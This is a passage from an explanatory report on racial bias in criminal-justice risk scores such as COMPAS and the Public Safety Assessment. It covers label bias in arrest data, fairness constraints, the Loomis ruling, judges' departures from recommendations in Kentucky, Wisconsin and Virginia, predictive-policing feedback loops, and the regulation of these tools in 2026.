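This conflict can arise even when two groups have the same base rate, if risk is spread differently within each group. Suppose everyone in one group has a 20% risk, while half of the other group has a 5% risk and half has a 35% risk. The average is 20% in both, but a court that detains everyone above 30% would detain nobody in the first group and half of the second.

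The estimates of 4% to 9% are rough because the dataset is small. They are averages over 100 random splits, each with only about 300 detainees in the test set. The calculation also gives every violent crime the same weight, gives every detention the same weight, and leaves out long-term effects. The researchers note that courts have options other than jail and release, such as supervision or social services, that might also reduce crime.

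### Whether rearrest measures the cost

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai reject this way of measuring the loss. Corbett-Davies and colleagues measured violent crime by arrests. If arrests overstate how much crime Black people commit relative to White people, a rule that predicts arrests less accurately may predict crime as well or better.

If police arrest only offenders, the argument fits in one line:

threshold for risk of arrest = threshold for risk of crime × an offender's chance of arrest

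Suppose a court wants to detain everyone with at least a 40% risk of committing a crime, and police catch 50% of White offenders and 70% of Black offenders. The court should then detain White defendants with at least a 20% risk of arrest and Black defendants with at least a 28% risk. These thresholds would apply the same standard of dangerousness to everyone, even though they appear to favour Black defendants in the arrest data. But if police caught both groups equally often, the same thresholds would be more lenient towards Black defendants and would make the public less safe.

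The argument is sound, but its importance depends on the offence. The clearest evidence that police arrest Black offenders more often concerns drugs, while the table's estimates concern violence. For robbery and assault, records show that police arrested Black offenders less often. Unless differences in reporting offset that gap, correcting for it would lower the threshold for Black defendants. Drug arrests could still distort the table's figures, because a defendant's record is an input to the predicted risk of violence.

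Cofone and Khern-am-nuai accept that a fairness constraint can overcorrect. They argue that it doesn't reduce public safety as long as it corrects for no more than the racial bias in arrests. Nobody has measured that bias for violent crime in Broward County, so assuming that the constraint would cause no increase in violent crime is as much an assumption as a 9% increase.

They also cite research on "model multiplicity", which has found that several models can usually perform a task about equally well. A developer who compares them may find one with a smaller racial gap and no loss of accuracy. This finding is a good reason to compare models, but it doesn't contradict the proof about thresholds, which assumes each person's risk is known.

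Their own experiment says less about the cost than it appears to. They trained models on COMPAS ratings, required one of them to rate similar shares of Black people and others as high risk, and then compared the predictions with rearrests. The table adds up their results for 1,244 people. (Their tables treat a low-risk rating as the "positive" result, contrary to the article's definition.)

| | Ordinary model | Model with the constraint |
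|---|---|---|
| People rated high risk | 300 | 23 |
| Of 441 people rearrested, rated high risk | 210 | 20 |
| Of 803 people not rearrested, rated high risk | 90 | 3 |

The second model came close to equality by rating almost everyone low risk. If a court detained only people rated high risk, it would release nearly all the defendants whom police later rearrested. Some people would welcome that many releases, but Corbett-Davies and colleagues asked what a court gives up for fairness if it still detains the same number of people, and this result doesn't answer that question.

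### The 12 to 19% gap in the COMPAS file

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai call the racial gap of 12% to 19% they found in the COMPAS data causal, but they describe it inconsistently. In their results, they write that the average Black person receives a risk score 12% to 19% higher than otherwise similar people. Later they call the same figures a gap in recidivism rates. The first description fits the analysis, because the outcome they analyzed was the COMPAS score and the file they used for this part did not record rearrests.

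The gap in scores therefore can't measure bias in arrests. The article cites another study to support its view that biased arrests are the cause. That study found a racial gap of about 11% in pretrial detention, which is similar to the gap in scores, but the similarity is weak evidence that biased arrests explain either gap.

The causal claim has a separate problem. The methods match or reweight people so that the Black and non-Black groups have similar recorded characteristics, and then compare their scores. The remaining gap is an effect of race only if the groups are also alike in everything else that affects the score. According to the article, the analysis controlled for criminal history, socioeconomic status and location. But the variables it lists include age, sex, marital status, language and legal status, and not earlier arrests or convictions, income or neighbourhood.

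Two people who match on the listed variables can therefore have very different criminal records and scores. In the federal data, criminal history accounted for two-thirds of the gap between people of the same age and sex, and it could explain much of this gap too. It probably wouldn't explain all of it, since ProPublica's reporters still found a gap after adjusting for the number of earlier offences. The list also includes the recommended level of supervision, which is presumably based on the score. Controlling for a consequence of the score can hide part of the gap, so the estimate could be too low as well as too high.

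Someone might object that the analysis should not control for criminal history, because unequal policing is one way race affects a person's score. The 12% to 19% would then include the effect of longer records and reasonably describe the disparity. But it wouldn't show that COMPAS gives different scores to people with the same record, or how much of the difference in records comes from policing.

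### Whether models amplify the gap

The article's other main finding is that common models widen the racial gap. In the COMPAS file, Black people were 2.07 times as likely as others to have a high-risk rating. When Cofone and Khern-am-nuai trained a standard statistical model on the file, Black people were 2.66 times as likely as others to get a high-risk prediction.

By the article's own measure, the model contributed about 17% of the final gap. The article attributes 21% of the final bias to the model and 79% to the data, but 21% is how much the gap grew relative to its original size.

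The experiment compares COMPAS with a model that imitates it. The ratings in the file are COMPAS's output, not the data Northpointe used to build it, so the result doesn't show that COMPAS amplified bias in its training data.

The growth probably comes from turning probabilities into yes-or-no predictions. Suppose 60% of people with long records are rated high risk, as are 20% of people with short records. Suppose also that half of Black people and a quarter of White people have long records. Then 40% of Black people and 30% of White people in the data are rated high risk. A model that predicts the more likely rating for each person will rate everyone with a long record high risk and everyone else low risk, so the shares become 50% and 25%. The ratio of the Black share to the White share rises from 1.33 to 2.

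If the model reported its probabilities instead, they would average 40% and 30%, the same as the rates in the data. A court could avoid this kind of amplification by using the probabilities, though the original gap would remain.

### How a few missing arrests can change the verdict

Tests of whether a tool is fair also depend on arrest records. In *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020) calculated how much label bias would overturn the results of such tests. They considered "hidden recidivists", people who reoffend without a new arrest. To keep the mathematics simple, they assumed that police make no false arrests and that only White defendants include hidden recidivists. The second assumption can be loosened, because the number of hidden recidivists can also represent how many more there are among White defendants than among Black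 defendants.

COMPAS passes a common test of calibration by race when the outcome is rearrest. If 4% of White defendants were hidden recidivists, meaning they reoffended but weren't rearrested, COMPAS could fail the test, depending on their scores. At 7%, it might fail whatever their scores. A second test, which compares the groups at each score, is even more sensitive. Twenty hidden recidivists would be enough to make COMPAS fail it if all of them had a score of 8. If at most about a tenth of the reoffenders at any score could be hidden, 30 would be enough.

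A failed test means only that the difference is too large to attribute to chance, and the case of 20 people with the same score is contrived. But the Broward file contains more than 2,000 White defendants, and police fail to solve most property crimes, so passing the test is weak evidence that COMPAS is calibrated to crime.

Fogliato and colleagues also asked what would follow if Black and White defendants actually reoffended at the same rate. For the rates to be equal, about 12% of White defendants would have to be hidden recidivists. The table uses ProPublica's figures to show the results if these hidden recidivists scored like other White defendants who were not rearrested, and if they scored like White defendants who were.

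| | Black defendants | White defendants, by arrests | White defendants, if hidden recidivists score like those not rearrested | White defendants, if hidden recidivists score like those rearrested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% | 23% | 16% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% | 55% | 48% |
| Reoffenders among those rated medium or high | 63% | 59% | 67% | 77% |

If Black and White defendants reoffended at equal rates, the error rates would still be unequal. In both cases, one of the two gaps in error rates would stay the same and the other would grow. The rough equality Northpointe relied on would disappear, because a White defendant with a medium or high score would be more likely to reoffend than a Black defendant with one. Northpointe also could not attribute the unequal error rates to different rates of reoffending.

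Label bias can also make a fair tool look unfair. Fogliato and colleagues built a risk score from Pennsylvania sentencing records, and it appeared to overestimate White people's risk when compared with arrest data. But if 6.9% of White reoffenders had escaped arrest, the score could have been calibrated to actual reoffending. In that case, a developer who lowered White people's scores to match the arrest data would have biased the tool in their favor.

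By the same calculation, the score underestimates Black people's risk if police miss more Black offenders than White ones, as they may for some violent crimes. The method shows how much a conclusion about the score's bias depends on the missing arrests, but it can't estimate how many arrests are missing.

### Legal limits on race-specific thresholds

A court that set different thresholds for Black and White defendants would face strict scrutiny, the most demanding test American courts apply, even if it was sure that arrests were biased. Strict scrutiny applies when a government treats people differently by race, and it requires the government to show a compelling interest and a measure that closely fits it. The Supreme Court's ruling against race-conscious university admissions in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023) makes such thresholds harder to defend. Uncertainty about arrests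 makes them harder still, because a government can't easily show that a correction fits a bias of unknown size.

Other changes carry less legal risk. A developer can drop neighbourhood from a model without using anyone's race. Some training methods use race to limit disparities, but the finished model doesn't need a defendant's race as an input. The legal scholar Deborah Hellman argues that the law probably allows developers to use race in deciding which other inputs a model should include, and Cofone and Khern-am-nuai rely on this view. They also argue that fairness constraints are not affirmative action when the constraints remove bias that the model itself added. That argument is weak for COMPAS because their experiment doesn't show that the tool added bias.

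US laws on employment, housing and lending also restrict neutral practices that harm one racial group much more than another, unless those practices are sufficiently justified. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai acknowledge that this doctrine, called disparate impact, does not cover every decision. They therefore propose a separate rule requiring companies that supply scores to courts and government agencies to make reasonable efforts to reduce proven racial disparities.

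## How courts use risk scores and how their decisions become new data

Improving a tool's inputs or changing its threshold affects a defendant only if the judge acts on the score, and judges often don't. *Judging Risk*, a law review article, reports that judges in Harris County, Texas, departed from recommendations to release people before trial as much as 66% of the time. A tool's racial effect therefore depends on the judges who use it as well as on its data.

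### Bail, sentencing and parole

At a bail hearing, a judge decides whether an arrested person can go home before trial, and on what conditions. The person has not been convicted, so the main concerns are whether they will return for trial and whether they will commit a crime in the meantime. A risk score tries to predict both. Bail tools are widespread, and an estimated 34.2 million people live in counties that use one of them, the Virginia Pretrial Risk Assessment Instrument, according to *An assessment of racial disparities in pretrial decision-making using misclassification models* (2023).

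A sentencing judge also has to decide how much punishment a crime deserves, and the risk of another crime has little bearing on that. The score usually reaches the judge in a presentence report, which describes the offender's history and circumstances. A parole board decides whether to release someone from prison. In a 2017 study of Pennsylvania's parole board, the criminologist Richard Berk found that risk forecasts changed which prisoners the board released but not how many.

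Much of the public debate about COMPAS concerns sentencing, but most field studies of judges examine bail decisions. The results may not apply to sentencing, because a judge who thinks a young offender deserves mercy has more reason to ignore a high score there than at a bail hearing.

### What the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed

Wisconsin prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty only to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him high risk on all three of its risk scales. His presentence report warned that the scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether someone goes to prison. The judge still cited them, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history, when ruling out probation. Loomis received six years in prison followed by five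 years of supervision.

Loomis argued on appeal that Northpointe's secrecy prevented him from checking the score's accuracy, that the score described a group and not him personally, and that COMPAS took his sex into account. He did not claim racial discrimination. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all three arguments in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), reasoning that he could check the 21 questions and answers about his record, that the judge had weighed other facts about him, and that using sex made the predictions more accurate. The answer about secrecy is the least convincing, because Loomis could confirm that the form correctly listed 12 earlier arrests but could not find out how much those arrests raised his score.

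The ruling lets judges consider COMPAS when they divert low-risk offenders from prison, decide whether someone can live safely under supervision, or set the conditions of that supervision. They may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. The score can't be the deciding factor on supervision, and the judge must give reasons for the sentence that are independent of the score. The permitted and prohibited uses are hard to separate in practice, since a judge who decides that supervision would be unsafe will usually choose prison.

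Any presentence report that includes a COMPAS score must also carry five warnings:

- Northpointe keeps the weights secret.
- The scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals.
- Some studies have questioned whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk.
- Wisconsin had not yet tested the tool on its own population.
- Northpointe developed COMPAS for corrections staff, not for sentencing.

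The warning about race doesn't specify how large any error is or whether a particular defendant's score is too high, so a judge who wanted to correct for it would have to guess. The warnings may not have changed Loomis's sentence. The trial judge said the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS, and the Wisconsin Supreme Court concluded that the judge had given the score little or no weight.

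### Bail recommendations in Kentucky

Judges in Kentucky received defendants' risk levels for years before anyone told them what to do with the information. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) reproduces the version of the tool that the state introduced in March 2011. It gave up to 24 points for the answers to 12 questions, and judges saw the resulting risk level but not the points. A pending case added 7 points. Earlier misdemeanours, missed court dates and a history of drug or alcohol abuse added 2 points each. A defendant with all four had 13 points, which counted as moderate risk. One earlier felony conviction would have raised the total to 14, which counted as high risk.

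In June 2011, a new law recommended that judges release low- and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money. About 90% of cases were rated low or moderate risk, but judges had been granting such releases in only 32% of them. The risk-scoring tool stayed the same, so researchers could separate the effect of the recommendation from the effect of the score.

*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) used 142,089 cases to compare the change in the rate of release without money bail for defendants who received a recommendation with the change for high-risk defendants, who did not. The recommendation raised this rate by 17.5 percentage points for White defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants, which opened a racial gap between people with the same scores.

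Most of this gap came from the judges' decisions. After the law took effect, Black defendants were 9.3 percentage points less likely than White defendants to avoid money bail. If judges had followed the recommendation in every case, the gap would have been 3.3 points, because Black defendants had higher scores on average. That is still wider than the gap of about 1.4 points before the law, but far more people of both races would have avoided money bail.

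About three-quarters of the racial difference disappeared when Albright's analysis allowed each judge to respond differently to the law, so judges didn't necessarily treat Black and White defendants in their own courtrooms differently. Judges with a higher share of Black defendants followed the recommendation less. Their response to it fell by about 4 points for every 10-point increase in that share.

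One possible reason is that Kentucky elects its judges, and those in racially mixed places may have felt that the recommendation gave them less political protection if a released defendant committed a crime. But the link with the share of Black defendants was no longer statistically significant once Albright accounted for whether a county was rural, so something else about urban courts could explain the pattern.

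### A randomised trial in Dane County

The best comparison between decisions with and without a score comes from Dane County, Wisconsin. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, researchers randomly chose half of the county's first bail hearings in which to show the court official in charge the defendant's Public Safety Assessment and a recommendation based on it. In the other hearings, the official saw neither.

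The scores changed some decisions. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) found that, among people who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new crime, officials released 45% without cash bail when they saw the score and 58% when they did not. But the rate of new criminal activity was almost the same in both halves, at 28% with the score and 27% without it. The researchers also found no significant change in missed court dates, days in jail or measures of racial fairness.

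The disparities therefore stayed roughly the same. Black residents made up 5% of the county's population but 44% of the people referred to its pretrial services between 2018 and 2020, according to the Government Performance Lab's *Advancing Pretrial Justice*.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed interim data on 1,891 of the cases. Officials required cash bail in 25% of cases without the score and 26% with it. Following the recommendation every time would have meant cash bail in 36% of cases, and for more people who would have stayed out of trouble without it. Showing officials the score did not significantly improve their accuracy for either White or non-White defendants.

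Danser and colleagues suggest two explanations. First, the scores did not predict well. People with high risk scores for missing court missed it only slightly more often than people with low scores. Second, bail itself may have had little effect. They estimate that a different bail decision would have changed the behaviour of only about 5% of defendants. If so, even a much better score could hardly have reduced crime, though it could have spared some people from paying bail.

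Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, adopted the same tool and released more defendants without an increase in missed court dates or new charges, according to MDRC's *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment*. The county also changed related policies, so the tool may not explain these results.

### Sentencing in Virginia

In the early 2000s, Virginia added a risk score to its sentencing guidelines for nonviolent felonies. The state wanted to keep low-risk offenders out of jail and prison, but judges were free to ignore the recommendation. (Several other states, including Alabama, Idaho and Oregon, also use some form of risk assessment at sentencing, according to an *Online Appendix* by Stevenson and Doleac (2023).)

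Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared offenders just below the low-risk cutoff, for whom judges were advised to avoid jail or prison, with those just above it. People one point apart are nearly alike, so a jump in sentences at the cutoff shows the effect of the recommendation. Those just below were 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Still, judges followed the recommendation less than half the time.

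To find the overall effect, they compared offenders who were eligible for scoring with those who were not, before and after the reform. Low-risk offenders received shorter sentences and high-risk offenders longer ones, so total incarceration for nonviolent offences stayed about the same. They found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. Statewide, they found no change in racial disparities, though they couldn't rule out a moderate increase in sentences for Black defendants relative to White ones.

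The disparity did grow in the courts where scores had the most influence. The Equal Justice Initiative, a legal advocacy group, reports that Black defendants there became 4 percentage points more likely to be incarcerated than otherwise equivalent White defendants, and their sentences were 17% longer. Stevenson and Doleac attribute this partly to Black defendants' higher scores and partly to judges treating Black defendants more harshly than White defendants with the same score. In their simulations, following every recommendation might also have widened the gap slightly, but this result depended on the method.

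Judges' departures from the score also helped young defendants. Young people reoffend more, so the tool gave them high scores, but judges often treated youth as a reason for leniency. The reform made young defendants 4 percentage points more likely to be incarcerated relative to older ones, and full compliance would have raised that to 15 points. In the published version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) add that strict adherence would nonetheless have reduced incarceration overall.

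Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* describes a newer study of more than 50,000 drug, fraud and larceny convictions in Virginia. Yi-Jen Ho and colleagues found that judges were more likely to refuse alternatives to jail for Black offenders whom the tool had rated low risk. Black offenders received about 6% fewer alternative punishments than similar White offenders, and their jail terms were about a month longer on average. As in Kentucky, White defendants benefited more from recommendations for leniency.

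A racial gap in judges' decisions about people with the same score doesn't prove that the judges were prejudiced, since they also see facts the score leaves out. But decisions made without a score aren't racially neutral either. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2020) estimated that differences in the risk of misconduct could explain only about a third of the gap in release rates between White and Black defendants in New York City.

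### When nobody can see what would have happened

To estimate that risk, Arnold and colleagues had to deal with missing outcomes, a problem in every dataset on released defendants. When a judge keeps someone in jail, nobody learns whether that person would have committed a crime if released. The next tool's training data therefore contain outcomes only for people whom earlier judges released.

Suppose two groups each contain 100 defendants with the same records. In both groups, half have a stable home, which the data don't show. Police would rearrest 20% of the people with a stable home and 40% of the others, so the rate would be 30% in each group if judges released everyone. Judges release everyone in the first group but only those with a stable home in the second. The records will show a rearrest rate of 30% for the first group and 20% for the second. If any input distinguishes the groups,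 a model trained on these records will rate the second group as safer, although judges treated it more harshly.

Strict bail decisions for Black defendants could therefore make their risk look too low, while a higher chance of arrest would make it look too high. The two errors might partly cancel, but rearrest records alone can't show whether they do.

One comparison in Ho's study has the same problem. About 14% of offenders reoffended when the judge followed a recommendation for an alternative punishment, compared with about 26% when the judge chose incarceration instead. Ho concludes that following the tool reduces reoffending. But judges may have incarcerated people who looked riskier for reasons the tool missed, and those people might have reoffended more often whatever sentence they received.

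Random assignment solves part of the problem. Imagine a trial that randomly assigns 1,000 defendants to judges who see the score and 1,000 to judges who don't. Judges without the score release 750 people without cash bail, and police rearrest 150 of them. Judges with the score also release 750, and police rearrest 130. Because assignment was random, both groups should contain about the same number of people, N, whom police would rearrest if they were released without cash bail. Judges without the score required cash bail from N − 150 of these people, and judges with the score required it from N − 130. Whatever N is, the score helped judges identify 20 more of them. It also led judges to release 20 more people whom police did not rearrest, so they made 40 fewer mistakes in total.

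Ben-Michael and colleagues apply this reasoning to Dane County. It requires that the score affect a defendant's behaviour only through the bail decision. This would not be true if, for example, a judge told defendants their scores and that changed how they acted.

New York offers another solution, because its courts assign judges to cases almost at random. If one judge releases nearly everyone, the outcomes of that judge's defendants approximate the risk of all defendants. Researchers can extrapolate from the pattern across stricter and more lenient judges to estimate the average risk for each race.

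### A feedback loop between two districts

Police decisions can also distort later crime records, and the distortion can grow. Suppose two districts each have 100 crimes a month. Residents report 20 in each district, and a patrol discovers another 30 in whichever district it visits. The records start with 55 crimes in the first district and 45 in the second, and police always send the patrol to the district with the higher total. After a year, the totals are 655 and 285. The first district appears to have more than twice as much crime, although both had the same amount. Even a lead of one crime at the start would eventually produce nearly the same ratio.

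The outcome depends on how police allocate patrols. If they split patrol time in proportion to recorded crime, residents' reports would slowly bring the totals back towards equality. Without those reports, the split would stay at 55 to 45, because each district's records would grow in proportion to the patrols it received.

In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2018), Danielle Ensign and colleagues studied a version with an element of chance. An urn contains one coloured ball for each recorded crime, with a different colour for each district. Each day, police draw a ball, put it back and patrol the matching district. If they discover a crime there, they add another ball of that colour. When the districts have equal crime, chance and the starting records determine the long-run split of patrols. When one district has more crime, even just 55% of the total, its share of patrols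 approaches 100%.

They also showed that police can correct for this by giving less weight to crimes discovered in places they visit often. If officers patrol one district on 80% of days and the other on 20%, a crime they discover in the second should count four times as much as one in the first. The correction applies only to crimes that patrols find, because residents can report a crime wherever the police are.

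Lum and Isaac used the Oakland drug records to simulate a feedback loop. They let a published crime-prediction algorithm choose places to patrol each day, and assumed that police would record 20% more crime in those places. The algorithm's predictions for the chosen places then rose further and further above those for the rest of the city. Because the 20% was an assumption, the simulation shows that a loop can happen but doesn't measure how strong it was in Oakland.

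These studies model policing rather than sentencing. A feedback loop through the courts would involve more steps. McKay notes that people jailed before trial are more likely to plead guilty. A conviction adds points to the next risk score, so a defendant detained because of a high score could get a higher one next time. But detention also prevents new arrests outside jail for a while, which would tend to lower later scores, and the patrol models can't show which effect is larger. In *Contagious Discrimination* (2026), Lu and Mungan develop a related theory, in which biased policing, charging and sentencing can reinforce one another even if courtroom rules ignore race.

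### Tools and rules in late 2026

PATTERN, the main US federal risk tool, affects release from prison rather than sentencing. The Department of Justice created it under the First Step Act of 2018, which requires regular reviews of the tool. Prisoners can earn time credits by completing programmes, and eligible prisoners with a minimum or low risk level can generally use those credits to leave prison earlier. The department's 2021 review found that PATTERN's general scale overpredicted rearrest for Black, Hispanic and Asian prisoners relative to White prisoners. COMPAS largely avoided this kind of calibration error in Broward County.

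In England and Wales, prison and probation staff use the Offender Assessment System (OASys). It combines an interview-based assessment of needs with statistical predictions, including those from the Offender Group Reconviction Scale. The results can inform the reports that courts read before sentencing. The Ministry of Justice has been developing a replacement.

British central government departments have had to publish information about their algorithmic tools since December 2024, but police forces don't have to. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (Jorgensen, Reilly and colleagues, 2026) reports that only two records of police tools had appeared as of 2025. For the study, 30 police officers, community representatives and academics assessed 13 uses of AI in policing. All four groups that filled in a form on predicting reoffending called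 such prediction an unacceptable risk, and they objected more to the idea itself than to how police might carry it out. Most participants already worked on racial disparities in policing, so their views may not match the public's.

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits. The ban does not cover systems that support a human assessment already based on objective facts about a crime. Other systems that police use to predict reoffending count as high-risk, as do those that help judges apply the law to a case. The duties for these high-risk systems were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest.

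The duties include impact assessments, transparency and human oversight, though critics cited by Jorgensen and colleagues argue that the exceptions for law enforcement are too broad. Requiring human oversight may also do little to reduce racial gaps unless someone checks how people use their discretion. Judges in Kentucky and Virginia made the final decisions, and in both states they followed lenient recommendations less often for Black defendants.
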